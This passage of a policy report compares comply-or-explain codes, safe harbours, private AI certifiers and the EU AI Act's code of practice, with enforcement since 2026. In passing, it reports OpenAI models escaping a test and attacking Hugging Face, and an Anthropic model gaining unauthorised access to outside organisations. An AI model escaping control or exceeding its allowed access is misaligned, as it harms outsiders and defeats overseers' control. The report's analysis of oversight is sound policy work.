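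The majority decided the case on the statute, did not rule on the constitutional objections, and did not hold comply-or-explain unlawful in general. But they did not accept that the rule was harmless because companies could explain instead of complying, so a body that imposes such a duty needs legal authority over the subject of the code. In Britain, Parliament has given the FCA that authority, and its listing rule still requires companies to explain if women hold less than 40% of board seats or if the board has no member from an ethnic minority.

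An American exchange that wanted AI developers to comply with a safety code or explain would therefore have to connect AI safety to the protection of investors. That might be possible, since an AI disaster could ruin a company's shareholders, but it would invite the same challenge. Congress or a state legislature could impose the duty directly, subject to the constitutional limits on compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech, because the judges thought it probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Requiring a developer to state whether an outsider tested its model would make it report a fact, but requiring it to justify that decision would come closer to compelling an opinion.

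### An untested frontier model

AI policy proposals seldom call for comply-or-explain by name, but several laws and proposals resemble it. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that under the EU's AI Act, a developer that does not follow the code of practice must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use recognised standards. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles under close oversight by regulators, then make the rules more specific over time. This is closer to "apply and explain", since a developer could not opt out of the principles.

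Under a full comply-or-explain rule, an expert body might write a code recommending that an outside evaluator get four weeks with every new frontier model before release. A statute would then require every company that trains models with more than a certain amount of computing power to state whether it followed the code, including private companies, which a listing rule would miss. A developer that skipped the outside test might write, "Our internal testing is extensive, and we consider it sufficient for this model."

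That sentence satisfies the law but gives the reader almost no information. The FRC's 2025 review describes a similar case. A company skipped the outside board review that the code recommends at least every three years, explaining that an anonymous internal questionnaire would encourage honest feedback. The FRC would have liked to know when the last outside review took place, why the company skipped this one, what the internal review found, and whether the company planned an outside review in future. An AI developer giving a similar level of detail would publish its internal results and name the last model that outsiders tested. If it skipped outside testing because no evaluator had secure enough facilities for the biological weapons tests, it could name the evaluators it had approached.

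The timing would also have to change. British companies explain their departures from the code once a year, which is acceptable for the make-up of a board but too late for a model that millions of people are already using. A developer would need to publish its explanation some weeks before release. It would have to give some details, such as exactly how a model could help with a weapon, to a government agency in confidence.

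Shareholders could read the public version but often could do little about it. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Other investors can complain or sell. Customers could choose another model, and journalists could publicise a bad excuse. In the example of five developers, a company would change its decision only if it expected to lose more than 6 from such reactions.

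### Readers who bear the risk

Even attentive shareholders with full voting rights may be the wrong people to judge the explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that skipping the test lets a developer release a month early and earn an extra $200 million, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $100 million. Shareholders who understood the explanation could still approve it, because they would expect to gain at least $100 million, while the expected cost to everyone else is about $900 million.

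A badly run board, by contrast, mostly hurts the company's own investors, so the investors who were expected to enforce the Cadbury code had a reason to care. Even they were often inattentive. The objection is therefore serious for AI, and any reply to it has to identify people other than investors who would read companies' explanations.

Britain has used comply-or-explain to protect more than a company's owners. The FRC convened a group because it worried that one of the few large audit firms might collapse. In 2007 the group proposed that these firms comply with a governance code or explain why they had not, arguing that the firms owed duties to the wider public (Hamilton, 2009). The accountancy profession published such a code in 2010. This is a precedent for the duty to explain, but it does not show who will act on a bad explanation.

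A regulator is the obvious candidate to review companies' explanations. In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, proposed that the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum federal standards. The public would then have a reviewer with expertise and legal power, but a regulator that can reject an explanation is enforcing a mandatory rule with exemptions. To remain comply-or-explain, the scheme would have to limit the regulator to asking questions and publishing its opinion. That would still be better than relying on shareholders, who rarely examine the reasons.

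Insurers and large customers can act without new powers, but only on risks that fall on them. An insurer will charge more to cover an untested model if it expects to pay for the damage, which depends on whether victims can sue the developer. A bank that buys access to a model cares whether the model leaks the bank's data, but has less reason to care whether it helps a stranger make a weapon.

The better argument for comply-or-explain is that safety practice is changing quickly and nobody yet knows which rules are right. British boards are an encouraging comparison. *UK regulator endorses comply or explain* (Hamilton, 2011) reports that the FRC credited the code with gradually raising expectations about board reviews when few firms offered such reviews, which would have made a legal requirement hard to impose. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) notes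 that the code also made independent audit committees the norm in Britain well before the EU required listed companies to have an audit committee. Outside testing of frontier models is at a similar stage. If every developer had to use an outside evaluator tomorrow, there might not be enough good ones. A comply-or-explain rule would create demand for them without stopping releases in the meantime.

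Companies took more than a decade to adopt audit committees, however, and the code could tolerate stragglers. An average compliance rate of 91% is good for company boards, but for misuse risks, the remaining 9% could undo most of the benefit because an attacker can pick the least careful developer. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that lighter regulation cannot stop competitive pressure from wearing safety down because it contains no binding standard. It proposes making release depend on an independent audit.

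Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggest deciding whether to make each provision of a code compulsory, or let companies explain departures from it, by comparing the number of specific explanations with the number of missing ones. Flexibility is valuable where companies often have good reasons to depart. Where almost everyone complies and the rest give no reason, the state loses little by making the provision compulsory. They suggested this for the minimum number of outside directors. For frontier AI, it is hard to think of a good reason not to publish a safety framework or report a serious accident, so those duties belong in a statute. Developers may have good reasons to disagree about how long an outside test should last or which methods it should use, and requiring them to explain could help regulators see which recommendations need changing.

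## Safe harbours and codes that count as evidence

Under comply-or-explain, a company gives its reasons for departing from a code to readers who may not care about them. A legislature can involve courts and regulators while keeping the code optional by setting out how following or ignoring it will affect a lawsuit or prosecution.

### Three legal uses of a code

A safe harbour blocks some or all of a victim's or regulator's claim over a harmful product if the company followed the code.

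Under a presumption of conformity, courts and regulators treat a company that follows the code as having met its legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. Much EU product law works this way, and the AI Act has its own version.

An evidential code also depends on a legal duty, but it works against companies that depart from the code. If such a company is taken to court, it has to show that it met the duty in some other way.

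| Device | A company that follows the code | A company that ignores the code |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Has protection from certain claims or penalties | Has the same liability as if there were no code |
| Presumption of conformity | Counts as meeting the duty unless someone shows otherwise | Must meet the duty without help from the code |
| Evidential code | Can cite the code in its defence | Must prove that it met the duty another way |

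Only the evidential code puts a new burden on a company that never agreed to it. The other two reward companies for joining.

In the earlier example of five developers, a reward has to be worth more than 6 to persuade a developer to take the safety step. A safe harbour can't be worth more than the liability it removes, so a developer that expects to lose only 3 to lawsuits will stay out. An evidential code works differently, by raising the expected fine for staying out. Suppose the fine for unsafe conduct is 24 and a regulator has a one-in-five chance of proving its case against a developer that skips the step. The expected fine is 4.8, which is less than 6, so the developer skips the step. If the code makes the case easier to prove and the chance rises to two in five, the expected fine is 9.6 and the developer does better to take the step.

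### Approved programmes for children's privacy

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. Congress also allowed private programmes to check companies' compliance. These are called safe harbours but work more like a presumption of conformity. Under the current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Safe harbor programs* (2026), a company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with most of the COPPA rule.

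A group that wants to run a programme sends the FTC its guidelines and a comparison with each relevant part of the rule. The FTC invites public comments and decides within 180 days. The guidelines must protect children at least as well as the rule does, and the programme must review every member at least once a year and discipline those that break the guidelines. When the kidSAFE programme applied, some commenters doubted that it could enforce its guidelines. It made changes and won approval in 2014, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program*.

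The FTC can revoke a programme's approval, but for two decades none lost it. In 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle, one of seven approved programmes, that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle's answer did not satisfy the agency, and the company withdrew when FTC staff said they would recommend revocation. Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, saw "a clear conflict of interest" in programmes that depend on fees from the companies they police. Earlier, in 2014, TRUSTe, which ran a COPPA programme among other privacy seals, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of seal holders.

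Few companies seem to have joined. In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) ran automated tests on 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and could link fewer than 300 of them to a programme. They found potential violations among the certified apps too. PRIVO, which runs one programme, rejected the charge of "rubber stamping" in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection* and pointed to the staff time its members spend fixing problems. Since 2025 every programme has had to publish its member list and give the FTC copies of complaints against members.

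COPPA's safe harbour programmes add no duties for companies that don't join them. COPPA binds those companies just as it binds members, and the FTC can seek penalties from them if they violate it.

### Ohio's defence for hacked companies

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is a safe harbour in the strict sense. When hackers steal customers' data and the customers sue the company for failing to protect it, the Act gives the company a defence to tort claims (claims for wrongful harm rather than breach of contract) if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised standard. The Act names these standards, which include the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the ISO 27000 series. When the issuing body revises a standard, companies have a year to conform to the new version. The size of the programme may depend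 on the company's resources and the sensitivity of its data.

The company has to prove that it qualifies. This can be expensive, because NIST does not certify anyone against its framework and the two sides may call rival experts. Utah and Iowa later passed similar laws, while Connecticut's protects companies only against punitive damages. There is little evidence of what these laws achieve, because companies do not register to use the defence, so nobody can count them, and few published court decisions mention it.

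Ohio's legislators wrote into the Act that it sets no minimum standard and creates no liability for companies that ignore it. A careless company can still be sued on the same grounds as before.

### Britain's approved codes of practice

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect workers and the public from risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. Section 16 lets the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, approve codes that give practical guidance on this duty. It must consult first and obtain a minister's consent. It can write the code itself or approve someone else's, so an industry's own code can acquire legal effect against the whole industry.

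Under section 17, breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors charge a company with breaching the underlying duty and prove that it departed from a relevant part of the code, the court treats the matter covered by that part as proved unless the company shows that it complied with the duty in another way.

In its code on legionella, a bacterium that spreads through water systems and can cause fatal pneumonia, HSE tells whoever is responsible for a building to appoint a competent person to control the risk. If a hotel appoints nobody, prosecutors need only prove that, and the hotel must then show that it kept its water safe by some other means. This applies even if the hotel never agreed to the code and nobody fell ill. In a 1993 case about the Science Museum's cooling towers, the Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger was enough for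 an offence.

The burden of proof shifts only in criminal cases, though a judge in a civil case may still treat the code as evidence of good practice. Deaths of employees at work fell from 651 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year recently, but the decline of mining and heavy industry explains part of that, so the codes' effect is hard to isolate. Ragnar Löfstedt, who reviewed safety law for the government in 2011, found support for the codes but recommended that HSE review them all, partly because businesses considered them long and technical.

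American courts apply a weaker version of the same idea. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner had to pay for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners had not adopted radios. Under the modern rule, following an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it can be evidence of negligence, but neither settles the case. Whether or not a frontier developer signed the Seoul commitments, a victim could therefore tell a jury that it published no safety framework when a dozen competitors had.

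### Private certifiers for frontier AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out the best-known plan to give AI developers a safe harbour. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, pass its checks and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that its users caused by misusing its models.

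A developer that behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. The protection also would not cover a model that escaped from a test and attacked strangers, so OpenAI would not have had it after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because phones have so many uses that such liability would make the company answerable for almost everything people do. Ball also worries that juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, case by case, and that lawyers would pursue whichever company had the most money. Ball thinks a specialist certifier would set better standards and update them faster. The objection to the analogy is that phone companies do not decide what their customers can learn from a call, whereas AI developers choose how to train a model and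 which requests it refuses.

### The fate of California's SB 813

In early 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar scheme in a California bill, SB 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an AI policy organisation where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier. The March version gave more protection than Ball's plan. The attorney general would designate the certifiers, and certification would defeat any claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The protection would also cover companies that used a certified model, not just its developer.

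The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives an example of how the bill's proposed immunity could go wrong. A company installs certified driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and sends the vehicles out anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family can sue neither the company nor the software's developer. McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The committee passed the bill 10–0, but it stalled in another committee that May.

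When California's SB 813 returned in January 2026, the digest in its Senate floor analysis no longer listed any liability protection (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now objected that it lacked "clear incentives". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. No developer has to hire one. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, and in a lawsuit the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This resembles the first half of the British rule but not the second, because a developer that refuses an audit does not have to prove anything. The provision on audit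 evidence may not help developers much, since courts could already weigh such evidence, as the state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out in 2025.

Other states have also taken up independent verification, mostly without the legal benefit for developers. Virginia ordered a study in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot soon afterwards. A bill in Minnesota would license verifiers. Ohio legislators discussed a presumption in favour of developers that complete verification, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.

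### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, while California's legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the state to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that this would avoid duplication, and that federal agencies could run tests involving sensitive information that a state could not. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the EU code, and it already had a testing agreement with the federal government.

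The proposal relies on a company's signature, but a company can sign a code and then break it. A testing agreement also serves a different purpose from a state law that requires developers to publish their safety plans. California adopted a narrower version of the proposal in SB 53, which lets developers comply through federal standards that the state has designated.

Illinois considered a stronger version of this idea in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which OpenAI supported. The bill would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing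 to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a federal testing agreement. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) does not list SB 3444 among the laws enacted by August 2026; Illinois passed a transparency and audit law instead.

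SB 3444 protected developers from liability only for the largest harms. Ball suggests the opposite as a possible compromise, with full protection for smaller harms and weaker or no protection above a threshold such as $500 million. Ball's approach makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent disasters.

### A developer that rejects the bargain

Under Ball's plan, a developer that refuses certification breaks no law. It can still be sued as before, and it may lose some customers, since schools and hospitals might prefer a certified product.

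The missing protection matters more when victims could expect to win more. In the earlier example, a $100 billion company that might cause a $1 trillion disaster had an expected loss of at most $100 million. Suppose it runs that risk every year because criminals might misuse its model, and that victims would win only one case in four because it is hard to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the attack. Its expected loss is then at most $25 million a year, and it would pay no more than that for protection from such claims. If certification costs $50 million a year, this risk alone won't persuade the company to join.

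Protection from frequent smaller claims, such as those from fraud victims, could be worth more. It would appeal most to big companies with many users and much to lose. A startup with few assets has less to protect, and a foreign developer with no American assets can ignore most American judgments. Raising liability for companies that stay out would make the bargain more attractive, but they would then be joining mainly to avoid the added liability.

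Ball took much of the plan from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies can choose between licensed private regulators but must choose one, so none can opt out of regulation.

### Weak certifiers and uncompensated victims

Certifiers compete for clients, and a developer may prefer a lenient certifier. Ball proposes that the commission revoke the licence of any certifier that ignored its clients' failures, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Careful developers would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. But an agency might hesitate to expose many developers to lawsuits because of one company's conduct, and the FTC's slow action against COPPA programmes adds to this doubt.

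Changing who pays the certifier looks more promising. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Anthropic proposed pooled funding for AI evaluators in June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). SB 813 as enacted lets verifiers take fees from the companies they assess if the fee does not depend on the result.

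The other main objection is that a safe harbour takes claims away from people who did nothing wrong. Revoking a certifier's licence after a disaster does not compensate the victims. Ball replies that the tort system compensates victims badly, since only about half the money reaches them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme has a compensation fund, which Ball's plan lacks. A levy on certified developers could finance one.

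A rebuttable presumption would let victims keep their claims, but it would give developers much less protection. Victims in a negligence case already have to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption that it was careful changes little. Legislators have to choose, because protection strong enough to attract developers would be unfair to victims.

An evidential code avoids that choice because it offers no immunity. A state could impose a general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and approve a code under it that recommends four weeks of outside testing. A developer that released a model without that testing could still defend itself, but it would have to convince a judge that its own precautions were as good, which would be harder than convincing shareholders. The US Constitution would probably limit this shift in the burden of proof to civil cases, since *Sandstrom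 v. Montana* (1979) bars presumptions that relieve prosecutors of proving part of a crime. The approving agency would also need to check that the code did not simply describe what the largest developers already do, because their competitors would have to justify every departure from it.

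## The EU code of practice and the developers that did not sign it

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, already uses a code to support general legal duties. The code dates from July 2025, and signing it is optional. As with Britain's workplace safety codes, a company that stays outside the code must show that it meets the duties in another way, but an AI developer can be required to show this before anyone has taken it to court.

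### Duties for every provider

The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks competently, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 gives every provider of such a model four duties:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules;
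- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as carrying systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

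These duties are broad, and Article 55 does not specify how long an evaluation should last or who should carry it out. Under Article 56, the AI Office therefore helps developers, researchers and civil society groups draw up codes that supply the details. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the first code, and about a thousand participants commented on it.

A provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until Europe's standards bodies publish a formal standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for formal standards, so the code has a slightly weaker legal status. But the Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other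 ways would have. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code is guidance on existing duties and creates no new ones. A company that breaks the code therefore risks a fine only if it has also broken the Act.

### The safety chapter

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides the code into three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers. The safety and security chapter, which contains ten commitments, is for the few providers with systemic-risk models.

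A signatory first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework defines risk levels by what a model can do and states which level the company would not accept. For each new model, the signatory must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It evaluates the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

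The signatory sends the AI Office a report on these steps by the time it releases the model. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, including by its own staff and by criminal groups. It must report an incident within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten days for a death.

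The chapter generally requires testing by independent outsiders as well as the company's own staff. A signatory can skip the outside testing if the new model is similar to one that has already proved safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not find any. The second exception accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but a company could abuse it by searching half-heartedly.

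*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the chapter with the Seoul commitments, six American state bills and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them require a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and some publication. CSIS concluded that the EU rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider set of harms than any current American state law.

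However, the code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments. Signatories send the full framework to the AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore be following the EU code while breaking its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

### Signatories and refusals

According to Kroet (2025), the first list of signatories, which the European Commission published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies. By September 2026 the list had 21, because eight small firms had dropped off and three companies had joined, including Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. The large American signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the best-known European one is Mistral.

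Google signed the code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He also objected to possible delays to approvals and the possible exposure of trade secrets.

Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". This objection has some merit, since the code mentions outside evaluators and Article 55 does not. But if Meta is right, it can leave out the excess measures and still comply with the Act. The option to comply by other means exists for companies in that position, and refusing to sign is a fair way to test the argument.

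Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach and thought other requirements would harm innovation. Because it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it has to show by other means that it meets the duties they cover.

No leading Chinese developer, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, has signed the code, and none has publicly explained why in detail. The same is true of Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, which did sign the Seoul commitments. Of the twenty Seoul signatories, eight have signed the whole EU code, xAI has signed part of it, and eleven have not signed. Some of those eleven may have no model that the Act covers, but the gap suggests that companies are more willing to sign a text that no regulator will use to check their work.

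### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two developers train identical models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each and plan to release them in Europe in March 2027. One has signed the whole code and the other has signed none of it. Both must notify the Commission that their model is above the threshold, and both have all the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
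| What it must show | That it did what the code describes | That its own methods satisfy the Act |
| If it uses no outside evaluators | It must fit one of the code's exceptions | It must convince the AI Office that its evaluation is still state of the art |
| Contact with the AI Office | Mainly checks on whether it follows the code | Probably more requests for information and for access to the model |
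| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |

According to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the AI Office intends to focus on whether signatories follow the code. It expects other companies to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. These companies may receive more questions because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

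A non-signatory that does everything in the code mainly faces extra paperwork. One that replaces the outside test with a better method of its own can still comply, but it won't know whether the AI Office agrees until the office has reviewed the method. One that skips the test has to defend that decision to a regulator that can fine it, whereas under comply-or-explain it would only have to publish a reason. A signatory that skips the test can't rely on its signature either, because it would have broken its commitment and the AI Office could ask how it met the Act.

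Before it could fine a company that gave a weak explanation, the Commission would have to find that the company had intentionally or negligently broken the Act. The company could defend itself and appeal to the EU's courts. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account any commitments the company made under a code when it sets a fine, so signing might reduce the amount.

In the example of five developers, the threat of a fine would put some pressure on a company whether or not it signed. A company with €200 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €6 billion, or 3% of its sales. A startup with €100 million in sales could be fined up to €15 million, or 15%. These fines would have little effect if the AI Office could not tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

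SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that the rules do not become enforceable until 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose the fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also order a company to change its practices, or to withdraw or recall a model.

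The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not postpone any of this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists its main changes, including later deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. The regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent expert staff.

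On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. The questions covered how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

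The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than thirty companies. It chose companies that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions, regardless of whether they had signed the code. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for failing to answer.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters another way. Mätzler's firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so it has seen such requests but also has an interest in companies taking them seriously. If Mätzler is right, the code is already the standard for companies that rejected it. Meta feared this, although the law still allows a company to argue that a measure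 in the code goes beyond the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies publicly known to have faced questions about specific accidents, both signed the code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office asked further questions in November about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, the companies' changes to their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

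It is unclear whether the Act covers these accidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's models escaped from a test. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as its use. Neither argument depends on whether the company signed the code, because the code cannot extend the Act. The Commission would have even less power over a developer that kept a dangerous model for internal use and sold nothing in Europe.

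In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has also begun to prepare for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

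But the staff is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September that put the AI safety unit at about 40. In the autumn, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, market bans. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used, and they want the EU to be able to check. A non-signatory that claimed to be just below the threshold would escape the safety duties unless the Commission found the claim to be false or designated its model.

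### Companies outside Europe

Under Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. It therefore binds Meta and DeepSeek if they offer covered models in the EU.

Under Article 54, a foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU before it releases a model there. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office. Open-source models are exempt from this rule as well, unless they carry systemic risk.

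A company can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe. For example, the licences for several Hunyuan models from the Chinese company Tencent exclude the EU. The Commission's guidelines partly close this gap. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the European market, the second company becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. This protects Europeans from the product, but a small software company lacks the means to evaluate a frontier model it did not train.

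The threshold also leaves out some capable models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took about a third of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission would have to designate a model below the threshold before the safety duties applied to it.

Enforcing the rules against a company with no presence in Europe is harder. EU data protection law also applies to some companies abroad, and in 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview had no office or customers in the EU and denied that the law applied to it. The French, Italian and Greek authorities had already fined it €20 million each, but it had not stopped. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company answered that European law did not apply to it. The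 app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

The leading American developers all want European customers. Meta can refuse to sign the code, but it would give up a large market if it refused to follow the Act.

### General validity and common rules

If too many developers stayed outside the code, the Commission might want to make it binding on them. Article 56, as adopted in 2024, seems to offer a way to do this. The Commission may approve a code by an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". An implementing act is a legally binding measure that the Commission adopts to carry out an EU law, in this case after a committee of member states votes on it.

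General validity probably does much less than an extension order. The phrase comes from Article 40(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, under which companies choose whether to join a code even after it has general validity. Trade associations write codes of conduct on personal data and submit them to a data protection authority. The Commission may then declare that an approved code has general validity, which lets companies across the EU rely on it. Companies outside the EU can also use it as a legal basis for receiving Europeans' data if they make binding promises to follow it.

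Lawyers disagree about whether "general validity" does more than extend a code's territory. One argument that it does is that codes under the AI Act are EU-wide from the start, so extending their territory would add nothing. General validity may therefore make the code apply to every provider.

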